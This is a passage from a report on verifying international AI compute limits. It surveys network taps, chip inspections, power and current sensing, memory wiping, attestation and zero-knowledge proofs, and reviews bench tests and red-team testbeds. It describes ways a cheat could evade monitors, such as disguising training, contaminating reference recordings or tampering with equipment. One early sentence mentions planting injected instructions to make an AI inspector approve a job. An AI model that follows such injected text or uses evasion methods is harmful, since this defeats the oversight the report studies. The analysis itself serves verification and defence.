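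Methods for judging a job's purpose are less mature. Checking a model against an approved list is a simple lookup, but deciding whether a conversation amounts to forbidden help with a weapon takes judgement, and the volume of conversations would require AI inspectors. The researchers Hausenloy and Li built an inspector on Claude that uses power, memory and temperature records to decide whether a job was training or inference (running a finished model). An inspector that reads the conversations would face prompt injection, in which a cheat plants instructions in the text telling the inspector to approve it.

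Taps are highly mature as commercial monitoring equipment, and recomputation has medium maturity. The full system has low maturity, at about technology readiness level (TRL) 2 to 3, because in June Cankaya still wanted critics to look for flaws in the design on paper before anyone tried to defeat it in a laboratory.

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes visits on which they would count the chips, look for tampering, audit the site's security and set up cameras, whose main purpose would be to show that declared chips do not leave. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, offers a model. Its inspectors chose one missile at a base instead of counting every warhead. GAO explains that they compared the number of warheads on that missile with a list the host had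 just handed over. An inspector could choose a rack of chips in the same way.

Inspection rates high on maturity because organisations already know how to do the stocktaking and guarding it requires. The main thing missing is a government willing to admit inspectors. Counting chips does not show what they are computing, unless the chips have no power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown, with the current cut at a single point, as the last resort when other checks leave too much doubt.

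New chips are easier to account for than old ones. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production.

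Existing chips are harder to account for than new ones. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, the research group Epoch AI identified the sites of about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips. It traced 78 per cent to an owner, but knowing the owner doesn't always reveal where the chips are. Epoch searched only for large sites, so governments with intelligence agencies should find more. The maturity of satellite observation is high for sites above about 10 megawatts and low for much smaller ones.

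Insiders may reveal violations that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, and they also suggest interviewing staff. How well these methods work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A secret training run carried out by a few dozen intelligence officers would be hard to detect this way.

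### Accounting for the chips' time

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are used for. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. They would have to establish that the computing they can see matches the reported division and that the company has no other computing.

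Neither is easy, because a company might report chips as serving customers when those customers are its own researchers, or do its research on another company's models. Lifland still argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips needs this kind of accounting. Even a rule that only requires a safeguard achieves little if a company can disable the safeguard on unmonitored machines.

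Much of the raw data for verified disclosure already exists. Cloud providers record chip-hours, power draw and network use to bill customers and detect fraud, and Ansari rates these records as deployable now. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, and they leave out chips that companies run on their own premises. Verified disclosure was still a proposal in November 2026, so it rates only about TRL 2.

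The accuracy required of the accounts depends on the rule. In a company with a million chips, an error of one percentage point amounts to 10,000 chips, which could reach the 10²⁴-operation cap in about three days. Small errors matter less under the rule Lifland favours, which limits the share of computing that goes to AI research. If the limit were 10 per cent and a company secretly used 11 per cent, research would go a little faster than agreed, but no single undetected run would defeat the rule's purpose.

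Verifiers can test such accounts from outside the computers with power or current sensors. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier reruns samples of the declared jobs, estimates how much power all the declared work should have drawn, and compares that estimate with the measured power. Measured power well above the estimate suggests undeclared work. Without a good estimate of how efficiently each job should run, a cheat could declare inefficient jobs and use the spare capacity for something else. Making such estimates is still a research problem.

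Power monitoring alone cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts, but a climate simulation can draw just as much for just as long. Ansari therefore rates power monitoring as deployable now for detecting heavy computing, and as near-term for recognising AI when combined with other signals. Classifiers that also used network and chip activity identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings. If the error rate were the same for all types of job, a data centre running 10,000 jobs a day that don't involve AI training would still produce 500 false alarms.

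Power readings are coarse, which is useful for a treaty because they reveal fewer commercial secrets than a copy of the traffic. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions early work by Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp on sorting workloads by the power signatures of AI chips without exposing those secrets.

A verifier could also try to make large training runs impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but giving the group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a big training run. According to the paper, this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the prover's code. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had added cables to get around the limit.

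### Wiping the memory

Memory wiping checks whether a machine's memory contains a hidden model. The verifier fills the memory with random noise, which the prover cannot compress, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it back. If the prover has kept a secret model in part of the memory, some of the noise must be missing or stored elsewhere. If the model takes up 5 per cent of the memory, each request has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a missing piece, and 100 requests will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent.

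The method depends on timing because the prover might fetch the missing piece from another machine. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, whereas a round trip to another server's memory takes 1,000 to 2,000. Cankaya believed a well-tuned probe could measure the difference, but knew of no demonstration that one could reliably distinguish two servers' memories over a data centre's network. Physically disconnecting the machine would also prevent the prover from using other machines.

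A successful wipe shows that the machine no longer holds hidden data in the wiped memory. A secret training run would lose its progress at each wipe unless the prover had smuggled a copy out. Wiping the working memory of a group of machines takes tens of minutes, which is a tolerable interruption, but wiping drives takes hours. Flash drives can also have spare capacity that a wipe may miss.

Earlier researchers tested related ideas on phones and single graphics chips, usually with a probe very close to the memory. Amodo Design has run initial experiments aimed at AI verification. The maturity of memory wiping for treaty verification is therefore low to medium, at about TRL 3 to 4. The method is appealing because it might need little new equipment. At the May workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND proposed using memory challenges or proofs of erasure to check what a data centre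 is doing without refitting its hardware.

### Evidence from the chip itself

In chip attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself with a secret key stored in the chip. Some AI chips can already attest that nobody has altered the software they are running and that they have loaded the expected model. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements, and the owner of a data centre has long periods of unsupervised access to the chips in which they could try to extract it.

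Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their messages. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But if the chip's cryptographic key leaks, a device in the right place can answer for a chip that is somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes protecting the key as the main security problem.

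Attestation is highly mature as a commercial product, although *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that current versions offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attack and typically do not suit large-scale training or the biggest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Its maturity is low for use between rival states, because the verifier would also have to trust the chip's maker, and one party to a US-China agreement would be relying on the other country's industry.

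Purpose-built chips might do more. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each counting down an allowance of computing. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would add 400 million transistors to an H100's 80 billion, an increase of 0.5 per cent. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Ansari notes that engineers designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them. Tamper-resistant metering is at TRL 2 to 3 on Ansari's scale. Developing the chips would take 18 months to 4 years, and spreading them widely enough would take another 4 years.

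### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation was done correctly, which anyone can check without seeing the private data that went into it. The prover could use one to show that the approved model produced a given answer while keeping the model's weights secret. The verifier would no longer need to put its own computers near the prover's data. Cankaya expects these proofs to eventually replace the sealed evaluation room.

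The obstacle has been the time it takes to produce a proof. An early system needed about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one run of a model with 81 million parameters. A later one, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip for a model with 13 billion parameters reading 2,048 tokens (word fragments). That is far too slow to prove every request a data centre handles, but an audit can prove just a sample. The audit in the earlier example, which checks 430 records a day to monitor a million chips, would keep about four A100s busy if every record were the size of zkLLM's test run. Frontier models are much larger, but Cankaya reports that the computation needed for a proof grows with roughly the square root of the model's size, so a model 100 times larger might need about 40 A100s.

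Cost may therefore be less of an obstacle than it first appears, but rounding is still a problem. The proofs work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips use floating-point numbers and round at every step. The computation in the proof therefore differs slightly from the data centre's, and the answers may not match exactly. A statistical test can accept a close match, but a cheat might exploit that tolerance. To remove it, researchers would have to reproduce the chip's rounding inside the proof, which is an open problem. Standard systems also reveal the model's architecture, which a company may consider secret.

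Zero-knowledge proofs of inference are at medium maturity, about TRL 4, based on laboratory results with mid-sized models. Proofs about training are less developed, and Ansari places them among the least mature mechanisms. A proof about a declared job cannot reveal an undeclared one, so the verifier would still need taps, meters or inspectors.

### The methods compared

In the table, low means TRL 1 to 3, medium means TRL 4 to 6, and high means TRL 7 to 9. The ratings are the author's estimates, except where Ansari is named.

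| Method | Claim it supports | Stage reached | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps, commitments and recomputation | Declared jobs ran as reported; little traffic is unexplained | Low as a full system; parts medium to high | Nobody had assembled and attacked the whole by June 2026 |
| Inspections and chip counts | Declared chips are present, or switched off | High | Access; no view of what running chips compute |
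| Satellites and public records | No large undeclared site exists | High above 10 MW, low for much smaller sites | Small or disguised sites |
| Audited allocation disclosures | Computing is divided among uses as reported | Low; underlying billing records deployable (Ansari) | Independent checks; hidden computing |
| Power or current sensing | Activity fits the declared work | Deployable for heavy computing, near-term for recognising AI (Ansari) | Deliberate disguise; false alarms |
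| Memory wiping | No secret model or training state in the wiped memory | Low to medium | Telling one server's memory from another's |
| Chip attestation | Expected software and model are loaded | High commercially, low between rivals | Stolen keys; trust in the maker |
| On-chip metering | A chip has done no more than its allowance | Needs research (Ansari) | No working tamper-resistant version; slow spread of new chips |
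| Zero-knowledge proofs | A committed model gave this answer | Medium for inference, low for training | Exact rounding; cost for the largest models |

The most mature methods find and count hardware. Methods for determining what the hardware is doing are mostly less mature, and a cap on training runs depends on them unless the parties are willing to switch the chips off. Parties to a treaty signed today could therefore probably verify a freeze on declared chips far better than a limit on how owners use those chips.

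### Why the forecasts differ

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Elsewhere they give the time needed as "a few years". One scheme they outline would combine purpose-built verification hardware in data centres with the kind of neutral data centre described earlier.

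The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and the treaty covers even the AI that armies and intelligence agencies use for secret work. An agreement that exempted military systems and covered only large sites might be verifiable sooner.

Baker and colleagues, writing in the same month, listed the research still to do but gave no date for completing it. They outlined a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but expected that cheats could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until that research had made substantial progress. The research includes confirming that a finished chip matches its published design, showing from intercepted traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, and building server enclosures that resist tampering. It also includes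 pilot programmes and red-team tests, which can force engineers to start a design again.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* found that the vast majority of the methods it examined needed years of research before they could be used. Cankaya's design, which came from the same institute a year later, is meant to be deployable in "weeks or months, not years". Cankaya sets this timeline as a requirement for the design and does not predict that a treaty could rely on a working system that soon.

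Much of the disagreement comes from estimates that start at different stages. Harack and colleagues include the time to develop the technology as well as install it. Cankaya looks at how fast a system can spread once its design is settled, and so chooses parts that suppliers can already deliver and fit to existing chips. Waiting for new chips would take much longer. Ansari's figures for on-chip metering add up to between five and a half and eight years.

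The remaining difference is mostly about access. Cankaya saves time by relying on guards, cameras and random inspections to prevent tampering, rather than on chips that both rivals can trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A government willing to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres could have some verification very soon, but one that keeps them out must wait, perhaps for a long time, for sealed devices or mathematical proofs that can replace inspectors.

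All these forecasts also depend on funding, which can easily lapse, as US spending on nuclear verification shows. GAO reports that NNSA's early-stage research office spent $9.1 million on arms control verification projects in 2018, $1.1 million in 2019 and nothing in 2020, before its spending recovered to $18.3 million in 2022. If funding for AI verification research followed the same course, work forecast to need five years of serious effort could take considerably longer.

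Weeks or months might be enough to fit a finished system to a few data centres if the owners cooperated, but it would probably take much longer before rivals could begin to rely on one. In June, Cankaya was still asking how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

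## What tests show, from the bench to hostile trials

By late 2026, published experiments gave some idea of how well the main methods work. Nearly all were bench tests with a few chips, in which the same experimenter played both the honest operator and the cheat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports one of the strongest results and describes its test conditions in unusual detail, which makes it a useful guide to interpreting the other experiments.

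### One chip, 23 hours of current

Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, an updated version of the H100. Kimpson assumed that the prover controls all the software on the chip but cannot touch the probe. The probe recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days. Every AI job used a language model with 168 million parameters, about a four-thousandth the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

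The permitted work was reading users' prompts, generating answers and idling. Most earlier detectors learned from examples of both permitted and forbidden work, which makes them best at recognising the disguises their designers thought of. Kimpson's detector learned only from permitted work. It divided the recording into five-second windows and scored each by how much its pattern of current differed from the permitted pattern. The threshold was the score that 95 per cent of windows in a second recording of permitted work stayed below. The monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows crossed the threshold.

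Kimpson then ran forbidden training on the chip, both openly and under five kinds of disguise. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the training windows. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among customer requests. The monitor caught all 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

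The monitor's weak point is its reference, the two recordings of permitted work. If inspectors leave one kind of permitted work out of both recordings, the monitor fails in an obvious way. In one trial where the reference included no idle time, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle.

Other mistakes are harder to notice. In one case, the detector was trained only on answer generation, but the recording used to set its alarm threshold also contained idle time. The threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to be working properly.

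A cheat could cause such a failure deliberately by training while the inspectors record the reference. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to a threshold recording of about 28 minutes, and the detector no longer flagged any part of one disguised training run. Testing the detector on known, undisguised training would not have revealed the problem, because it still flagged more than 99 per cent of that. A useful test has to resemble the disguised work that inspectors are worried about.

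Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions, with inspectors as witnesses. In a rough check, references made from about four minutes of answer generation on one day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

### How much 188 catches can prove

A perfect score does not mean a miss rate of zero. If the monitor really missed a fraction m of such episodes, and each episode were an independent trial, its chance of catching all 188 would be (1 − m)¹⁸⁸. That chance falls to 5 per cent when m is about 1.6 per cent. The experiment therefore rules out miss rates above 1.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and leaves open anything below. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

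The episodes were not fully independent, however. In 47 of them the alarm was already on at the start, and Kimpson counted these as caught. Without them, the remaining 141 catches allow a miss rate of up to 2.1 per cent. All the episodes also came from seven recordings on one day. If episodes within a recording tended to succeed or fail together, the test would amount to seven trials, which would allow a miss rate of up to about 35 per cent. The right upper limit is probably between the two, and more recordings on more days would narrow the range.

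All 188 episodes also used the same general disguise, which alternated training with permitted work. Kimpson tested the other four disguises in separate recordings. None of the five was adapted to the detector, whereas a cheat with a copy of the equipment would adapt theirs.

### When the disguise is new

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) shows how much a new disguise can matter. Gargiulo and Kulp also measured the current of one H200, but with 17 published models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. They used 930 five-second recordings to train a classifier to distinguish training, inference and other work. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data.

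They then recorded 680 examples of training under four disguises. To imitate an unexpected attack, they taught the classifier three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each disguise in turn. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but between 48 and 88 per cent under the other, depending on the model. A cheat could look for a model whose training is hard to detect, and repeated checks of that model might keep missing it.

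Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the trace this disguise leaves, and detection rose to at least 98 per cent. This was the right response to a failed test, but they had already seen the attack when they built the new defence. Only a test against another unfamiliar attack would show whether the improved detector is better in general. Kimpson's experiment did not include this disguise.

Averages can hide the same problem. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, an earlier study of chips' built-in sensors by Rahman and Tajdari averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy across 20 families of disguise, but reached only 42.6 per cent on the hardest. A cheat will choose a disguise likely to work, so the second figure is the relevant one for a treaty.

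The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. At those speeds, the 29-day forbidden run on a thousand chips would take between 40 and 94 days, which gives inspectors more time to notice other evidence of cheating.

Kimpson also tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors on the new recordings. The one trained to recognise disguises labelled every window of permitted prompt reading as training. The other mostly accepted prompt reading but completely missed one disguised training run. These results don't fairly rank the methods, because the recording equipment differed somewhat and Kimpson could not fully reproduce the original accuracy even on the original data. They suggest that a detector's score in one setting may be a poor guide to its score in another. Both studies used chips hosted by Amodo Design.

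### One false alarm in nine hours

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds good for a single chip. If it were typical, and each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor, the number of false alarms a day would be

100,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 270,000

That is about three a second. If an inspector could deal with each one in ten minutes, the site would need more than 5,000 inspectors working eight-hour shifts.

A single false alarm is not enough to estimate the rate precisely, though. If false alarms occur independently, observing one is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an average of between 0.025 and 5.6 in the same period. For Kimpson's monitor, that means between one every 350 hours and one every 1.6 hours.

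| Average time between false alarms on one chip | False alarms a day from 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| 1.6 hours (worst case compatible with the test) | 1.5 million |
| 8.8 hours (as observed) | 270,000 |
| 350 hours (best case compatible with the test) | 7,000 |
| One year | 270 |

The 8.8-hour test was also mostly easy, because the chip was idle for 8.35 hours. The single alarm came during that idle time. The monitor watched the chip generate answers for only 0.475 hours and raised no alarm, but that is too short to exclude a rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. The test included no prompt reading. A data centre whose business is answering questions would spend most of its time reading prompts and generating answers, which the test covered least.

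A longer test could settle this with fairly little computing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms occur less than once a year on each chip, a tester needs about three chip-years of operation without a false alarm, which a thousand chips would complete in 26 hours.

### Combining checks

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to check again before raising an alarm. In Kimpson's test, 0.6 per cent of the five-second windows in which the chip was generating answers crossed the threshold. A chip produces 17,280 windows a day, so raising an alarm for each crossing would mean about 100 false alarms per chip per day. If the errors were random and independent, the chance of three or more windows in five crossing the threshold would be about two in a million.

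The detector's real errors followed a pattern. Every answer-generating window that it wrongly flagged was the first of its run, which suggests that it was reacting to the start of a job. A site that constantly starts jobs might produce many more of these errors than Kimpson's chip did. Repetition helps against random noise but does little against errors that recur under the same conditions.

A second sensor can help with such mistakes if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the verifier follows each current alarm with an unrelated check, such as a look at the network traffic, which wrongly confirms one false alarm in a hundred. The 270,000 alarms would fall to 2,700, and an equally accurate third check would reduce them to 27. But requiring the checks to agree also means missing more real violations. If each of the three catches 95 per cent of violations and an alarm needs all three to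 agree, the combination catches about 86 per cent.

These figures assume that the checks fail independently, but a software update could change the current, the traffic and the timing of the work at once and set off all three checks.

The verifier can also compare alarms across chips, because a large training run needs many chips at the same time. At Kimpson's observed rate, a group of 1,000 chips would raise about two false alarms a minute. If the verifier investigated only when 20 chips in the group raised an alarm within the same minute, false alarms alone would almost never trigger an investigation, while training across the whole group probably would. A cheat could respond by using a few chips in each of many groups, but this would slow the run and increase traffic between the groups.

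Some combinations work better because one method supplies what another lacks. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden computing a power meter can rule out. A meter measures energy, but the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the prover controls all of these. A prover can therefore do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. Leaving aside idle power and cooling, the limit is

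hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (highest cost − lowest cost) ÷ cost of a hidden operation

where the highest and lowest costs are the most and the least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use. If that range is 1.0 to 1.5 units of energy, and a hidden operation costs 0.5, every declared operation can provide cover for a hidden one. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

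On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that a monitor relying on power readings alone could miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a number format that runs twice as fast as the declared one. This is a worst case that a real cheater might not achieve, but one schedule they tested hid work equal to at least 0.41 times capacity.

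If the verifier could also rerun the declared work to see what resources it should need, the range of plausible values would shrink. With this and the other restrictions considered, the limit fell to 0.059. That is a large improvement, but 5.9 per cent of a site with 100,000 H100s is still equivalent to 5,900 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in about five days.

This result is consistent with Kimpson's single-chip experiment. Total energy use is a poor measure of how much computing took place, but the pattern of the current within each second can be a good guide to the kind of computing. There is less evidence that this works for a whole site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the study of site-wide power draw described earlier, tested its detector on simulated traces, each with one dominant workload over a background of smaller jobs.

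Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* also favoured combining hardware, cryptography and external measurement, because these fail in different ways.

### Rerunning a model to the last bit

Current sensing can show that a chip did something unusual. Recomputation tests a declared job directly, but verifiers have had to accept near matches because of the rounding differences described earlier.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether the differences are random. Cankaya ran models from several developers, including Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, on rented Nvidia chips with unmodified software. When the chip type, software, number format and division of the model among chips stayed the same, repeated runs with the same inputs matched in every bit, even between A100s from two cloud companies.

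One exception was the model Kimi-K2-Thinking, which gave varying results. Cankaya traced this to a routine in which parts of the chip add their numbers in whatever order they finish. Such routines are now rare in inference software. Changing the conditions also changed the results. For example, a major update to Nvidia's mathematical library shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent.

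In the second part of the experiment, Cankaya tried to predict the rounding without using the same chips. The emulator runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step. A language model consists of layers, each with an attention part that relates words to one another and a feed-forward part that processes the result. For the feed-forward part of Qwen3 4B, the emulator exactly matched four types of Nvidia chip (A100, L40, L40S and H100). For the attention part, it matched all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared on a 4,000-token text.

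Requiring an exact match leaves no tolerance for a forger to exploit. The rounding also provides evidence, because the last digits would often change if the prover secretly used different software or another type of chip, or added extra requests to a batch, though some changes in batch size left the answers untouched. Some developers also use software designed to give the same answer whatever the batch size, which removes this clue, so the two sides might have to agree on which software is allowed.

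The amount of computing required looks manageable. Cankaya considers a daily audit of 3,200 requests, slightly more than the 3,000 records in the earlier example. Each request is about 6,000 tokens long and goes to a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors, and Cankaya expects emulation to require at least ten times as many. With very long requests and a sample ten times larger, the arithmetic alone would occupy about 275 processors, before the same increase for emulation.

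All this applies only to inference on Nvidia chips. Training relies more on routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although Cankaya notes that developers of frontier models already prefer predictable alternatives. The emulator also handles only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, whereas most frontier models are sparse and use only some of them. Repeated runs of several sparse models did agree exactly, which is encouraging.

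The experiment also tested reproducibility with an honest operator. Nobody tried to get a forged record past the checker or to supply false information about the software.

### What small tests reveal about daily operation

Bench tests can also reveal practical problems that a design on paper would miss. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested the proposal, described earlier, to slow the connections between groups of chips, using two servers with two A100s each. In one comparison, training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times as much as inference, which sent about 10 kilobytes a second.

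A limit of 1 megabyte a second therefore separated the two easily. However, loading a model onto the chips before it could answer anything exceeded the limit, so an honest operator would have set off an alarm every time. Generating images also came close to the limit, at about 700 kilobytes a second.

They also tried a training method designed to communicate less. It cut the traffic between servers from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but sending that much at 1 megabyte a second would still take 28 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the limit withstands basic attempts to get around it, but they admit that the set-up lacked realism in several ways, for instance because the monitor was software running on the prover's own machines. Better training methods could reduce the traffic further.

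Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* uses measurements on H200 hardware to estimate that wiping the working memory of one tray of GB200s, a newer Nvidia system, would take 43 minutes.

Storage drives were much slower. A drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed down after the first 12 gigabytes and averaged about 160 megabytes a second, so filling one terabyte took more than an hour and a half. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage might take over 24 hours to fill, which would leave the owner no time to use the machine if an inspector required a complete wipe every day.

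Amodo's first published figures were wrong because they left out part of a security requirement, and the firm publicly corrected them. Such errors are easy to make when the same people design, test and report on a method.

### Amodo's pilot and Lucid's testbed

Two projects are trying to test more than single components. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. It would test whether the tap records the right traffic, whether the records match the declared jobs, and whether the reruns agree with the records. Amodo checks the reruns with DiFR, a statistical comparison that allows for small differences, so success would not by itself demonstrate the exact matching in Cankaya's experiment. The announcement gives no results.

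Amodo also publishes a status report on the 17 engineering tasks that taps and recomputation require. Most had not started or had fallen off track, according to the documentation of *Fides*, an open-source test version of such a tap.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the other project, which is designed to let somebody else attack the system. Lucid, a start-up, is installing verification equipment on two servers with eight H100s each. The servers belong to a working cluster at a government-funded research institute and will run live workloads. The equipment is meant to check claims about where the chips are, whether they did the declared work, and which model was loaded.

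Lucid builds and repairs the system. The institute has authority over the attacks and sets the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. The red team will try attacks including physical tampering, false sensor readings, forged statements about the software and hidden communication. Before testing begins, both sides agree on how to publish the results, including failures. This arrangement is much better than a company testing its own product. The attackers should also have access similar to a prover's, since their institute runs the cluster.

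The project has 18 months to meet specific pass criteria. The system must estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent on H100 benchmarks, and it must detect both network traffic above an approved level and unauthorised movement of the chips. Lucid must also fix every serious vulnerability that the red team finds.

The first of these marks would be too loose for a strict training cap, because a 10 per cent margin at a site with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough for the three-day run calculated earlier. Lucid itself describes the system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

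Lucid's announcement contains no results yet. It also names neither the institute nor the government that funds it, which makes the red team's independence hard to judge. An outsider cannot tell how skilled the attackers are, how much time they have, or whether a failure would embarrass the institute.

Researchers may soon also be able to test their own equipment in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers qualified researchers free access to a cabinet there if they commit to publishing their findings. Lucid does not guarantee that the cabinet will contain AI chips, so it may suit tests of power meters and cabling better than tests of workloads.

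### What a convincing trial would need

A trial that rival governments could take seriously would need attackers who gain something by succeeding. They should have physical access to the servers, a copy of the equipment to practise on, and enough time to improve an attack after it fails. The developers should finish the system before the attacks begin and not change it until they end. Otherwise, they may simply be adjusting the detector to catch each attack as it arrives.

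The main result should be the success rate of the best attack. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this attack escapes detection less than 1 per cent of the time, the monitor would need to catch about 300 independent attempts without a miss. That limit would apply only to the best attack the testers found. For a treaty between major powers, some of the testers should probably come from the intelligence services that would later have to defeat or defend such systems.

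Scale needs to be tested separately. Lucid describes the step from two servers to 100,000 chips as unsolved, and says the hardest parts are the number of devices and the difficulty of confirming that each one is properly installed. A fault that affects one cable in a thousand might never appear in a small pilot but would appear constantly in a large data centre. A trial could grow in stages, perhaps from one rack to a thousand chips and then to a whole building, with the same attackers at each stage.

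Live customer traffic is hard to replace with a simulation. Kimpson's chip served one model, and the detector needed a recording of everything the chip was allowed to do. A commercial site may serve dozens of models to customers whose habits change by the hour, so it would have to declare and record far more. Kimpson did not test how quickly that burden grows. A test on live traffic would also show whether the equipment slows paying customers' requests, which could decide whether a company is willing to keep it.

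Tests should use chips of several makes and ages. All the workload experiments described here used Nvidia chips, and those by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp used only the H200. Chinese data centres also run Chinese chips. A US-China agreement would need a method that works about equally well on both countries' hardware, or one side would face closer scrutiny.

A trial also has to last for months, even though a thousand chips can collect three chip-years of data in little more than a day. A one-day trial might not include a software update, a chip replacement, a new model or a heatwave that strains the cooling, any of which could change the signals that a monitor relies on. Several months would also show how staff behave once they are used to the equipment and annoyed by the alarms.

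Finally, the organisers should fix the pass marks in advance and publish both successes and failures. If ten teams test a method and only the two successful ones publish, readers will think it far better than it is. Instructions for a successful attack could help a future cheat, so the organisers may need to withhold them until the developers have repaired the fault. They can still report at once how many attacks succeeded, how long each went unnoticed and how many false alarms the staff had to investigate.

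## Building equipment that both rivals can trust

Even if an American network tap survived such a trial, run by American engineers with American intelligence officers as the attackers, China would have little reason to rely on it. The unit delivered to a data centre may differ from the one that passed, and anyone who had altered it would have made sure that it behaved normally under test. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, calls such an alteration a "hidden switch" and warns that performance testing will not find it.

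The verifier fears that the prover has doctored the equipment so that it always reports compliance, while the prover fears that the verifier has sent a spying device. Equipment that reads all the traffic of a leading AI company's data centre would be very useful for spying.

### Who held it last

Nuclear arms control has separate names for the checks that address these fears. In *authentication*, the verifier establishes that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it to falsify the results. In *certification*, the prover establishes that the equipment is safe on the site and reveals only what the parties agreed to reveal. Every device needs both, and White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, notes that a simple, open design makes both easier.

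Engineers on both sides read the source code, X-ray the circuit boards and compare them with a reference copy from a trusted supplier. Tolk also recommends "blind buys", in which a party buys parts anonymously so that an adversary can't tamper with them first. For certification, the prover's engineers also look for leaks through stray radio signals or sound.

The conflict is over custody, because either side could alter the device while holding it alone. If the verifier authenticates a device in its own laboratory and the prover then takes it away to certify it, the verifier no longer knows whether this is the device it approved. If they swap the order, the prover has the same problem.

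Tolk's rules settle this in the prover's favour. After certification, only people the prover trusts may be alone with the device. Once the device has measured something secret, the verifier can't take it away to examine, because the secret may still be in its memory. From then on, the verifier depends mostly on seals and tamper-evident cases.

Random selection helps before that point. Suppose the prover delivers 20 identical units and the verifier picks five to take home and cut open. If the prover doctored ten units, the chance that all five are clean is under 2 per cent, but if it doctored only one, the verifier will miss it three times in four. The verifier should therefore also choose the unit that goes into service at random, which leaves the prover a one-in-twenty chance of getting its doctored unit into service. This assumes that an engineer who opens a doctored unit can recognise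 the alteration, which is far from certain with modern chips.

### The Trilateral Initiative

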